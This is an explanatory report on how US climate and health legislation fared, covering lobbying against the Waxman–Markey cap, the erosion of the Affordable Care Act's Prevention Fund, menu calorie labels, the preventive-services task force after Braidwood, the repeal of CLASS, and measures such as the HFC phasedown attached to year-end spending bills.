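Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to *Learning from past climate policy failures* (Meng 2019). Some of that money supported the bill, so the total does not show whether lobbying helped or hurt the bill's chances overall. Meng and Rode (2019) tried to work that out in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*.

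Meng and Rode first estimated what each publicly traded company stood to gain or lose. They compared changes in share prices with changes in the odds that a climate law would pass, which they took from daily prices in a prediction market. If the odds fall by 10 percentage points and a coal company's shares rise by 1 percent more than other market conditions would explain, investors seem to expect that raising the odds from zero to 100 percent would cost the company about 10 percent of its value. This method does not rely on what companies said about the bill.

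Meng and Rode then matched these gains and losses to lobbying records. Companies spent more when they had more at stake, and expected losers' spending appeared to be more effective than expected winners'. The economists put this result into a model in which companies compete to change a bill's odds of passing. They calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 percent to 42 percent, as Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reported. They valued this drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

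These numbers assume that bettors judged the odds reasonably well, that investors understood how a complicated bill would affect each company, and that companies spent their lobbying money rationally. The study covers only publicly traded companies and their reported lobbying. It leaves out Koch Industries, a private company whose owners helped fund the opposition, and it does not measure the effects of advertising or the Tea Party. The 13 points therefore estimate only one kind of influence. Even without that influence, in the model, the bill still has a 45 percent chance of failing.

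Meng and Rode also suggest that Congress could have improved the bill's chances by aiming free allowances more precisely at the companies whose opposition hurt it most. This supports USCAP's basic method, though Skocpol's evidence suggests that satisfied companies could not have won over many Republicans.

### The clean-energy money in the stimulus

Congress had passed a large climate measure four months before the House vote. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus that Obama signed in February 2009, contained roughly $90 billion for clean energy, including money for home insulation, power lines, batteries, and wind and solar projects. This spending drew far less debate than the cap because legislators were voting on a package of nearly $800 billion to rescue the economy.

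The stimulus needed 60 votes in the Senate too, and it got exactly 60, three of them from Republicans. Its energy provisions subsidized companies and households and imposed almost no prohibitions. The government borrowed the money, so the provisions didn't raise anyone's electric bill.

A small part of Waxman–Markey became law in the same way. The bill had included "cash for clunkers", which paid people to replace old cars with more efficient ones. The bill's managers removed it because Congress had just enacted a nearly identical program in an emergency spending law that also funded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

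The money did much less to guarantee lower emissions than a cap would have. Most of it was temporary, and subsidizing a wind farm does not force a coal plant to close. But Congress did enact it, and chose subsidies again when it returned to climate change in 2022.

### Breadth, visible costs and the 60-vote rule

The 60-vote rule was the immediate obstacle, but the stimulus and the health bill both passed despite it. Democrats had helped keep the rule in place for climate bills. Some of them apparently valued it because it spared them from casting a decisive vote, so Democrats might have struggled to get even 51 votes for the bill under reconciliation.

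The bill's breadth probably helped it in the House. The farm title, the allowances for utilities and the flexible electricity standard addressed objections from members whose votes the sponsors needed. Breadth also made the bill long and hard to explain. The narrower Senate plans fared no better, but they came late and had few organized supporters, so they are weak evidence of how a narrower bill would have done.

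Visible costs best explain why this bill failed when the other two passed. The acid-rain program also imposed costs, but on far fewer companies, and most households never noticed it. A carbon cap would have affected the price of nearly everything that uses energy, and voters in coal-dependent states would have paid more than most. The sponsors tried to offset those costs with free allowances. Such concessions could win votes from both parties in 1990, but by 2010 a Republican who accepted one risked losing a primary.

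Because the bill failed, the EPA kept the powers over greenhouse gases that the House had voted to limit. The Obama administration then used them to regulate emissions from cars and power plants without a new law from Congress.

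## Public-health provisions in the Affordable Care Act

In March 2010 the House passed the Affordable Care Act by 219–212, the same margin as the climate bill nine months earlier, but this bill became law. Legislators argued mostly about its extension of health insurance to millions of people through Medicaid and subsidized private plans. The Act also set up a fund for disease prevention, required restaurant chains to post calories, made insurers cover the full cost of many screening tests and vaccines, and created CLASS, a public insurance program for long-term care. Few legislators based their votes on any of these other provisions.

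By late 2026, the prevention fund had received a little over half of its promised money. The menus covered by the law listed calories. The free screenings continued, but the health secretary had fired the leaders of the panel that chooses them. Congress had repealed the CLASS insurance program more than a decade earlier, before it insured anyone.

### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

Public-health advocates had long wanted money that did not depend on annual spending bills. The Senate health committee proposed $80 billion over ten years, and the final law provided $15 billion through the Prevention and Public Health Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service (*Prevention and Public Health Fund*, 2024). The Fund was to grow from $500 million in fiscal 2010 to $2 billion in fiscal 2015 and stay there permanently.

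That permanence exposed the Fund to cuts. Legislators who want to pay for something new look for an offset, a saving elsewhere that budget officials will count against the cost. They can't easily use next year's ordinary grants, because Congress hasn't approved those yet. But the Fund's money for every future year was already in law, so Congress could cut a later year and spend the savings at once without taking away a service anyone was already receiving.

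Five laws reduced the Fund. The sums below follow from the yearly amounts that the Congressional Research Service lists.

| Law | Main purpose | Cut through fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and jobs law, February 2012 | Extend a payroll tax cut and unemployment benefits | $6.25 billion |
| 21st Century Cures Act, December 2016 | Fund medical research and speed up drug approval | $3.5 billion |
| Stopgap spending law, December 2017 | Keep the government open and children's insurance funded | $750 million |
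| Budget law, February 2018 | Raise limits on annual spending | $1.15 billion |
| Omnibus spending law, December 2022 | Fund the government for a year | $275 million |

The 2018 law slightly increased the Fund's money in the first few years and cut it by more in later years. From 2013 the Fund also lost 5 to 7 percent a year to sequestration, automatic cuts Congress adopted to reduce the deficit.

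| Fiscal year | Promised in 2010 ($ millions) | Under later laws | Available after automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2011 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 949 |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 928 |
| 2015 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 927 |
| 2016 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 932 |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 931 |
| 2018 | 2,000 | 900 | 841 |
| 2019 | 2,000 | 900 | 844 |
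| 2020 | 2,000 | 950 | 894 |
| 2021 | 2,000 | 950 | 896 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 943 |
| 2023 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 943 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 1,300 | about 1,226 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,226 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 1,525 | 1,438 |
| Total | 29,000 | 17,075 | about 16,170 |

In 2013 the health department also diverted $454 million, almost half of that year's total, to help people enroll in the Act's new insurance plans. The department argued that insured people get more preventive care, but both supporters and opponents of the Fund objected. Since fiscal 2014 Congress has decided each year where the money goes. It stopped the grants for community projects, which had received $226 million in 2012 for work such as making sidewalks safer.

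Most of the Fund goes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Adjusted for inflation, CDC's main budget never exceeded its 2010 level through 2023, which suggests that Congress used the Fund partly to replace ordinary grants. It seems to have done so again in fiscal 2026, when CDC got $212 million more from the Fund than in the previous year but its annual appropriation fell by $232 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). CDC might have lost even more without the Fund, but Congress had promised an expansion in the Act.

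This substitution may now protect the Fund, which supplies 15 percent of CDC's main budget and about two-thirds of the agency's money for immunization and respiratory diseases. Legislators who abolished the Fund would have to replace that money or accept large cuts. The Trump administration asked Congress to abolish it in fiscal 2027. The physician Jeremy Faust (2026) reported in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* that the year before, Congress had rejected the administration's broader plan to cut and reorganize the health department, and that it was about to do so again.

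### Calorie labels on menus

Restaurant chains first fought calorie labels in court. New York City began to require them in 2008, the state's restaurant association sued, and a federal appeals court sided with the city in February 2009. By then other cities and states had passed their own laws, with different requirements. New York's rule applied to chains with at least 15 restaurants nationwide, while California counted only restaurants within the state. Philadelphia's law also required printed menus to list salt and fat. A national chain would have had to design separate menus for different places and change them whenever another city passed a law.

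In 2009, the National Restaurant Association agreed to a federal menu-labeling rule, and health advocates accepted that it would preempt, or override, state and local rules on the same matter. Under the Act, chains with at least 20 locations must show calories on menus and menu boards and provide other nutrition facts on request. States and cities can't impose different labels on those chains. A smaller chain can opt into the federal rule to avoid the local ones.

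Compliance still did not begin until May 2018, eight years after the Act passed. FDA had to decide what counted as a restaurant, and its final rule of 2014 included supermarkets, convenience stores and cinemas that sell prepared food. These businesses had not been part of the bargain, and they resisted the rule. Pizza chains complained that their customers ordered by phone and that toppings allowed millions of combinations. FDA delayed the rule, and Congress delayed it again through the spending law of December 2015. The Trump administration then postponed it another year, days before it was due to take effect in May 2017.

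New York City then announced it would enforce the same requirements itself. Restaurant, supermarket and convenience-store groups sued, and the city agreed to wait for the federal date. By then, McDonald's had been posting calories nationwide for almost five years.

The labels have had a small effect on what people buy. Bryan Bollinger, Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen compared Starbucks purchases in New York with those in Boston and Philadelphia, which had no labels yet. Calories per purchase fell by 6 percent in New York, almost entirely because people bought less food or different food. Drink orders hardly changed. Joshua Petimar and colleagues (2019) followed 104 fast-food restaurants in three southern states. The average order fell by 60 calories, or 4 percent, when the labels appeared, but more than half of that reduction had disappeared a year later. A 2025 review by Cochrane, a network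 that pools medical evidence, found that people selected 1.8 percent fewer calories on average with labels, or about 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal.

Companies may have responded to the national rule more than customers did. Anna Grummon and colleagues (2021) found that dishes large chains introduced after the rule took effect had about a quarter fewer calories than those introduced before it, though the chains did not change their existing dishes. This finding does not show that people ate less, because customers may not have ordered the lighter dishes.

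### Free preventive care

The Act requires most private insurance plans to pay the whole cost of certain preventive services, with nothing for the patient to pay at the visit. About 100 million privately insured people use the benefit each year, according to KFF's *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, an analysis by a health-policy research group. Congress did not write a list of services. It made the requirement follow the recommendations of three bodies:

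- the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts that grades screenings, counseling and preventive drugs;
- the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises CDC on vaccines;
- the Health Resources and Services Administration, a federal agency that supports guidelines for women and children.

If the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommends a new cancer test by giving it a B, insurers must cover the test without charging patients and spread the cost across everyone's premiums. This requirement takes effect after a delay of at least a year. If the task force gives the test a C, insurers can still charge patients. Coverage can therefore change with the medical evidence without a new vote in Congress, but it depends on who grades that evidence.

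A Texas company, Braidwood Management, and others challenged the arrangement, objecting on religious grounds to covering drugs that prevent HIV infection, which the task force had recommended. Their main constitutional argument was that the task force's members had been improperly appointed. The Constitution requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, "principal" officers of the United States. A department head can appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a confirmed official supervises. The health secretary had appointed the task force's members, and a statute required them to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Braidwood argued that nobody supervised such a panel, so its members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed.

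In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (June 2025), the Supreme Court rejected the challenge to the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force by a vote of six to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the task force's members were inferior officers because the secretary of health and human services supervised them. The secretary could remove them at will, since no statute restricted removal, and could review and block their recommendations. The Harvard Law Review explains that the secretary can use these powers together by replacing members during the one-year delay before a recommendation takes effect, and so prevent it from taking effect.

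The coverage requirement survived because the Court found that a political appointee controlled the panel. The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025) pointed out that the decision left patients' coverage unchanged but gave Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. more power over what it would include. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, had dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee earlier that month.

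Kennedy canceled the task force's July 2025 meeting. A government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and the department postponed the one scheduled for March 2026. Five members' terms ended that winter, and in May they still had no successors, according to the Miami Herald's *US Health Secretary Kennedy fires heads of key preventive health panel*. By then Kennedy had called the panel "lackadaisical" and fired its chair and vice chair. Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Fires Leaders of Preventative Services Advisory Panel* (2026) reported that the dismissal letters cited updated "governance and oversight procedures." Kennedy named eight new members in September (Reuters, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health panel*, 2026).

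The task force considered recommendations on November 19 and 20, 2026, for the first time since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), published by the health researchers' association AcademyHealth, gives the meeting a mixed review. Members asked sensible questions about evidence, and the department streamed much of the discussion. But some members said that department officials had edited the task force's recommendation on cervical cancer screening and removed references to race and ethnicity. Officials called the changes editorial and declined to reopen public comment.

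All 16 members now serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, whereas the department used to ask candidates to sell the investments in question. *Kennedy & crew's chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages* (Schwitzer, 2026) reports that three of the new members had to sit out the discussion of cervical cancer. The conflicts matter because an A or B grade can be worth a great deal to a company that sells a test.

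None of this canceled the grades that earlier panels had given, so insurers still have to cover those services. The damage so far is mostly delay. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, noted that the task force issued fewer recommendations in 2025 and did not publish its required report to Congress on gaps in the evidence. Stobbe (2026) reported in September, in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, that vaccine recommendations had also stalled. The Braidwood case continues too, and a lower court is considering whether the secretary properly approved the vaccine committee's and the agency's recommendations.

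### The CLASS program

CLASS stood for Community Living Assistance Services and Supports. Workers could choose to pay a monthly premium. After paying for at least five years, they would receive cash if they became disabled and needed help with tasks such as bathing or eating. The benefit had to average at least $50 a day and could last for life. Senator Edward Kennedy had championed the idea so that families would not have to spend their savings on care.

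The program could not turn away people in poor health or charge them more, and nobody had to join. Suppose 100 workers are eligible and 10 of them will each need $100,000 of care. If everyone joins, each must contribute $10,000. Healthy workers may decide this is too much. If 50 of them stay out, the other 50 must pay $20,000 each to cover the same $1 million. If 30 more leave, the remaining 20 must pay $50,000 each. Insurers call this a death spiral. Employers avoid it in ordinary health plans by covering nearly all their staff and paying much of the premium.

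The chief actuary of Medicare warned about this danger before the Act passed. The sponsors kept CLASS anyway, and they had an incentive to because it counted as a saving under the budget rules. The program would collect premiums for five years before paying any benefits, so the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would reduce the deficit by $70 billion in the first decade, about half of the savings that the sponsors could claim for the whole law. Kent Conrad, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, called CLASS "a Ponzi scheme of the first order" but still voted for the Act.

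An amendment by Republican Judd Gregg required CLASS to cover its own costs for 75 years. The Act also barred the use of taxpayers' money for benefits. The department tried for 19 months to design a plan that met these conditions. Its actuaries estimated that a basic version would cost $235 to $391 a month, and perhaps as much as $3,000 if mostly unhealthy people joined. The designs most likely to stay solvent excluded or restricted people in poor health, and the department's lawyers doubted that the Act allowed this. In October 2011, Secretary Kathleen Sebelius told Congress that she saw no workable way to start the program.

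The Congressional Budget Office then stopped counting the $70 billion, so repealing CLASS no longer appeared to cost anything. Congress repealed it in January 2013, before anyone had enrolled, as part of a package that prevented a large tax increase.

### Repeal votes and lawsuits

When a court finds one part of a law unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest can stand without it, a question lawyers call severability. In a package, a challenge to the main provision can therefore lead a court to strike down all the others.

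The Act required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty. In 2012 five Supreme Court justices upheld that requirement as a tax. The other four would have struck down the entire Act, so one more vote would have ended menu labeling, the Fund and free screenings. These four justices accepted that the calorie labels could work without the insurance provisions, but saw no reason to believe that Congress would have passed them separately. On this reasoning, a court that strikes down the main parts of a package can also strike down a measure that needed the package to pass.

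Congress reduced the penalty to zero in the tax law of December 2017. Texas and other states then argued that a requirement that raised no money could not be a tax, and that the whole Act was invalid without the requirement. A federal judge in Texas agreed in December 2018. An appeals court agreed about the requirement but told the judge to reconsider whether the rest of the Act was invalid too. In *California v. Texas*, in June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the challengers could not sue, because a requirement without a penalty did not harm them. The justices did not decide whether the rest of the Act could survive without the requirement.

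Republicans in Congress also tried dozens of times to repeal the Act. They came closest on July 28, 2017, when a narrow repeal bill failed in the Senate 49–51, with John McCain among the three Republicans who voted against it. The drafters had limited the bill to items they thought 50 Republicans could accept, including abolishing the Prevention Fund. They were using budget reconciliation, as Democrats had for the Act's final changes, which made it much easier to cut the Fund's money than to repeal a labeling rule for restaurants.

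The campaign against repeal was about insurance. The Congressional Budget Office predicted that the repeal bill would leave about 16 million more people uninsured, and by 2017 polls regularly showed more people in favor of the Act than against it. The Fund would have had little chance of attracting that support by itself. Being part of the Act exposed the Fund to repeal, but it survived because people wanted to keep their coverage.

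### Which provisions lasted

Four features might explain why the provisions fared so differently.

| | Money others can take | Organized support | Benefit people notice | Official discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention Fund | Yes | Health groups and state agencies | Rarely | High until 2013, then limited |
| Calorie labels | No | Large restaurant chains | Yes, but small | Needed to start the rule |
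| Free preventive care | No | Doctors, patients and makers of tests and drugs | Yes | Needed for every update |
| CLASS | No | Groups for older and disabled people | None yet | Needed to start the program |

The Fund had money that Congress could redirect to other programs, which explains its losses well. Calorie labels and screenings had no such money, because restaurants pay for the labels and insurance premiums pay for the screenings. But this doesn't explain why CLASS, which also had no money to redirect, was the only one of the four provisions that Congress repealed.

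Organized support helped less than its size might suggest. In 2023, 111 health organizations wrote to a Senate committee to oppose further cuts to the Fund. They could ask legislators for money but had little to offer in return. The restaurant chains had a more practical reason to defend the federal rule, even after they had paid to comply with it, because without it they would have faced many local ones. But their support did not prevent the delays, because pizza chains and supermarkets had different interests.

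Noticeable benefits seem to have protected provisions best. The Fund and CLASS had the least visible benefits and did worst. The requirement for free preventive care faced a serious lawsuit and a hostile secretary, yet the Trump administration defended it in court. The calorie labels are a weaker example, because customers see them every day but would probably not campaign to keep them.

Officials' discretion affected all four provisions, so discretion alone can't explain why one disappeared. Sebelius supported CLASS but stopped it because the Act's conditions made it unworkable. FDA took years to issue its menu rule, but had little left to do once the chains had printed their menus. Free preventive care needs new decisions every year. Although patients would quickly notice if a secretary ended free mammograms, few would notice if the panel never graded a new test.

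## Climate and health measures in year-end spending bills

In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act to cut the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 85 percent. These gases cool most American refrigerators and air conditioners, and many of them trap over a thousand times as much heat as carbon dioxide. The act was a small part of a 5,593-page bill that funded the government for a year and provided $900 billion in pandemic relief.

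Congress has used similar bills to raise the tobacco age, close a gap in the FDA's powers over nicotine, prepare for pandemics and extend tax credits for wind and solar power. In December 2024, its leaders agreed on another large set of health measures. They dropped most of it within two days, after Elon Musk and President-elect Donald Trump attacked the bill on social media.

### How leaders put the bill together

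The fiscal year begins on October 1, and Congress has seldom finished its spending bills by then. It usually passes a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, that keeps agencies open until a date in December or later. By that date, leaders have to agree on a full-year bill, pass another stopgap or let agencies close. As the deadline approaches, sponsors of unrelated bills ask leaders to attach them to the spending legislation.

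For *Just How Unorthodox*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) interviewed ten people who had worked on these bills, most of them congressional aides. The aides said that leaders rarely attach a provision until the committees that handle the subject have "cleared" it. That normally takes the consent of the "Four Corners", meaning the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. Any of the four can refuse. The top Republican and Democrat in each chamber, known as the "Big Four", settle disputes that the committees could not and judge which additions will gain or lose votes. Each side accepts some provisions it dislikes in return for getting its own included. Leaders then publish the text, sometimes only hours before the final vote.

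A Senate aide told the two political scientists that a sponsor who shows up the day before is too late. Successful sponsors have usually spent months collecting supporters and promises.

Reynolds and Hanson also traced 235 non-spending provisions in the omnibus laws of 2007 to 2016. Members had already introduced 94 percent of them as bills or parts of bills, but these had gone through fewer hearings and committee votes than major laws of the same years. Nobody keeps a list of the provisions that leaders turned down, so the figures cover only provisions that became law. The aides also had reason to speak well of a process they ran.

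### Why refrigerant makers wanted a federal law

Companies adopted HFCs to replace the chemicals that Congress phased out in the ozone title of 1990. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. In 2015 EPA used the 1990 title to ban HFCs in uses that had better substitutes, and two HFC manufacturers sued. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 that EPA could not make companies replace a chemical that does not deplete ozone (Congressional Research Service, *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Efforts to Ban Hydrofluorocarbons*). Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote the opinion.

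Honeywell, which makes replacements for HFCs, and the Natural Resources Defense Council both asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling (Francisco, Wood and colleagues, 2018, *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*). The Court declined, so anyone who wanted national HFC limits needed a new law.

Honeywell and its competitor Chemours had invested in the next generation of refrigerants and wanted buyers for them. Other countries had agreed to phase down HFCs under the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, so the export market for the old products would shrink. Nine states had adopted their own HFC laws between 2018 and 2020, and six more were considering them, according to Brookings' *When climate policy works*. Manufacturers did not want to design different air conditioners for different states. Some companies, including Boeing and home appliance makers, still had doubts,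 but Brookings argues that the split in industry kept opponents from blocking the law as fossil fuel companies had blocked limits on carbon.

### The failed attempt of March 2020

Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the AIM Act in the fall of 2019. Companies in both states make replacement refrigerants. In March 2020 the two senators offered it as an amendment to an energy research bill by Lisa Murkowski and Joe Manchin, which combined dozens of smaller bills and looked likely to pass. Fox News reported that at least three dozen senators supported the amendment and that 17 Republicans had co-sponsored it.

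John Barrasso, the Wyoming Republican who chaired the environment committee, said the amendment should go through his committee first. He also wanted it to bar states from setting their own HFC standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan energy bill meant to reach Trump's desk is stuck*. Carper offered a compromise based on a 2016 chemical safety law, which had let state rules stand until federal ones took effect, but Barrasso did not accept it in time (E&E News' *Lawmakers seek deal for vote on heat-trapping gases*). The White House also opposed the amendment, and Republican leaders refused to allow a vote on it.

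*Marquee Energy Innovation Bill Stumbles on Senate Floor* (Thomas, 2020) reports that Kennedy retaliated by blocking everyone else's amendments. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said he would vote against the energy bill unless the HFC amendment got a vote. On March 9 the cloture motion won only 47 votes, with 44 against. Kennedy and 15 other Republicans joined 28 Democrats in voting no (Senate Press Gallery, 2020). The dispute over the HFC amendment, which never got a vote, had helped to stop a bill containing requests from more than 70 senators.

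### The Carper–Kennedy–Barrasso agreement

Barrasso's committee spent the spring collecting comments from companies and other groups. Some companies backed a ban on state rules, but the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), the main manufacturers' association, was less worried about such rules. It noted that states had stepped back from regulating earlier refrigerants once a federal program was working, according to NRDC's *Bipartisan HFC Bill Gets Socially-Distanced Senate Hearing*.

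The three senators announced a deal on September 10, 2020. AHRI's *Summary Barrasso-Carper-Kennedy Amendment* (2020) describes its main terms:

- Six uses of HFCs get guaranteed supplies: medical inhalers, defense sprays, certain foams for boats and trailers, semiconductor manufacturing, critical military equipment and fire suppression on aircraft.
- States may not restrict HFCs in those six uses for five years, and EPA can extend the ban for up to five more.
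- EPA can tighten the schedule only if someone petitions for it, not before 2025, and only to match what the market has already done. If the limit is 30 percent of the baseline and companies use 25 percent, EPA can lower the limit to 25 percent but no further.
- EPA's restrictions on HFCs in a particular industry cannot take effect until a year after the agency issues them.

The senators did not change the 85 percent cut. Supplies for the six uses come out of the national limit, as did the extra allowances for certain utilities in 1990, so favoring a bear spray maker in Wyoming does not raise total production.

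Barrasso got much less preemption than he had sought, because the six uses account for only a small part of the market. States could still regulate HFCs in air conditioners and supermarket refrigerators, and California approved strict rules for both that December. An association of air-conditioning contractors told ACHR News that it was disappointed.

The deal also removed the bill's opening findings. AHRI's *The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act* (2021) notes that the final text focuses on economic benefits and does not mention climate change. Sen. John Kennedy had always promoted the bill as a jobs measure. His office named two Louisiana plants whose jobs it would protect, one of which belonged to Mexichem, which had sued to stop EPA's 2015 rule.

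The energy bill stalled again that fall, even though the HFC dispute had been settled. Leaders then put the AIM Act and much of the energy bill into the year-end package. The Senate passed it 92–6 on December 21, hours after the text came out.

A few conservatives noticed the HFC provisions and objected. Steve Milloy, who had worked on Trump's EPA transition team, called them "climate communism" and urged a veto of the whole package, according to Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus* (2020). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, said the law would benefit two corporations at the expense of consumers. Honeywell and Chemours did stand to gain, though chemical makers and environmental groups expected consumers to pay little. Trump threatened not to sign the package, but his complaints were about foreign aid and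 the size of relief payments. He signed it on December 27.

### How the HFC limit works

EPA gives companies tradable allowances to produce or import HFCs. The total number of allowances shrinks in steps from a baseline that reflects past use of HFCs and the chemicals they replaced.

| Years | Limit as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
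| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| 2036 onward | 15% |

Allowances are based on warming effect instead of weight. The statute assigns each gas a value, such as 1,430 for HFC-134a, long the standard refrigerant in cars, and 675 for HFC-32, which many newer air conditioners use. A company with allowances equivalent to 143,000 tons of carbon dioxide could make 100 tons of HFC-134a or about 212 tons of HFC-32. It can sell more refrigerant under the same limit if its customers switch to a gas with a lower value.

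EPA estimated that the AIM Act would prevent the equivalent of 4.6 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions through 2050, with net benefits of more than $272 billion, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee. When the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, the Act had already given EPA the powers needed to comply with it.

### Lawsuits and the 2026 rule

In June 2023 the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA's requirement that companies ship HFCs in refillable cylinders, because the Act had not authorized it. Choice Refrigerants brought a more serious challenge, against the allowance system itself. It argued that Congress had handed lawmaking power to EPA by letting the agency divide up a valuable market without saying how. A unanimous panel rejected this argument in August 2025, finding that the Act gave EPA enough guidance (Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Upholds U.S.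 EPA's HFC Cap-and-Trade Program Under AIM Act*).

Choice appealed to the Supreme Court with the support of 21 states. The manufacturers' associations sided with EPA. Their *Brief in Opposition* (Dawson, Meyers and Lorenzen, 2026) argued that Congress had copied a system that had worked since 1990, and that Choice's real complaint was the size of its own share. The Court declined the case on June 22, 2026 (The Climate Litigation Database, *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*). A ruling for Choice could also have limited what Congress may delegate to other agencies (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, 2026).

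The Trump administration has meanwhile loosened the parts of the program that the Act leaves to EPA. A 2023 rule limited the warming effect of refrigerants in new equipment. For many supermarket systems, the limit was 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), issued in May, raises it to 1,400 times until 2032 and lets installers install remaining air conditioners made or imported before 2025. EPA expects the changes to save $976 million through 2050. According to Resnick's *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff*, it also expects them to add emissions equivalent to 68.1 million tons of carbon dioxide. That is about 1.5 percent of the emissions the agency had expected the Act to prevent. NRDC challenged the rule in court in July.

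The national schedule is in the statute, so EPA cannot relax it by regulation. The 2020 agreement also makes it hard for a future administration to speed it up.

### Tobacco, nicotine and pandemics

The December 2019 spending law raised the federal minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. Nineteen states had already done so. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and Tim Kaine of Virginia, both from tobacco-growing states, sponsored the change, and the Senate health committee had approved it that June as part of a bill on medical costs. Altria and the vaping company Juul publicly supported it. Health groups also wanted the higher age, but some objected that the companies were backing it to head off a ban on flavored vapes, which the law did not include.

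FDA's authority originally covered only products made or derived from tobacco, and some vape makers escaped it by switching to nicotine made in a laboratory. Puff Bar, a brand popular with teenagers, did this after FDA ordered its flavored products off the market. In March 2022 Congress used an overdue spending bill to extend the definition of a tobacco product to nicotine from any source. Health groups strongly supported the change, and large tobacco companies had no reason to defend rivals who avoided a review they had to pass. Small vape manufacturers and shops objected that it would drive them out of business and send customers back to cigarettes, but they had few allies in Congress. The law gave companies 60 days to apply for authorization, and FDA received applications for about a million products.

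The PREVENT Pandemics Act became law as part of the December 2022 omnibus spending bill. Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate health committee, had worked on it for more than a year, and the committee had approved it 20–2 in March. The act created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, required the Senate to confirm CDC directors from 2025, and restricted federal funding for research on dangerous pathogens in certain foreign countries. The committee's bill would have set up an independent inquiry into the response to COVID-19, but negotiators left that out.

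The new safeguards depended heavily on the next president. The Trump administration left the White House office largely unstaffed in 2025. That July, Susan Monarez became the first CDC director confirmed by the Senate. The administration fired her less than a month later.

### Oil exports for wind and solar credits

In December 2015 Republicans wanted to end a 1970s ban on exporting crude oil. The House had already voted to lift it, but President Obama opposed that bill. Democrats wanted to extend the tax credits for wind and solar power. The wind credit had lapsed, and the main solar credit would have dropped from 30 percent to 10 percent after 2016. The year-end bill ended the export ban and extended the credits for about five years, with gradual reductions.

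Neither side had persuaded the other, and environmental groups continued to oppose oil exports. Independent refiners objected to ending the ban because it had kept their crude oil cheap, so negotiators added a tax break for them. The trade was public more than a week before the final votes, when the Associated Press reported that Republicans were optimistic about ending the ban, according to a summary by SEJ (2015), an association of environmental journalists.

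### The collapse of December 2024

On December 17, 2024, leaders of both parties released a stopgap spending bill of more than 1,500 pages. Its health section followed months of preparation and weeks of talks between the parties. It would have renewed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main law on the country's readiness for outbreaks and biological attacks, whose spending authority had run out in 2023. It would also have renewed a law on opioid addiction, extended Medicare coverage of remote appointments for two years and regulated pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, according to Axios' *What's in the health care deal* (2024).

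The next day Musk repeatedly attacked the bill in posts and threatened Republicans who supported it. Trump then told them to vote no. Both complained of expensive and unrelated provisions, and a pay raise for members of Congress attracted particular anger. The health measures seem to have had little to do with their opposition. The pharmacists' association NCPA wrote in *End of year funding package trainwreck* (2024) that Musk's criticisms had nothing to do with its priorities, and Trump had promised to "cut out the middlemen" in the drug business that same week.

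House leaders replaced the bill with a 116-page version that dropped the pandemic renewal, the opioid law and the pharmacy rules (Axios, 2024). The House rejected that version, largely because it included the debt-limit suspension Trump had requested. On December 20 the House passed a third version without the suspension by 366–34, and the Senate passed it by 85–11 (Managed Healthcare Executive's *Spending Patch Averts Shutdown, Has No PBM Measures* (2024)). Of the original health measures, only short extensions of some programs remained.

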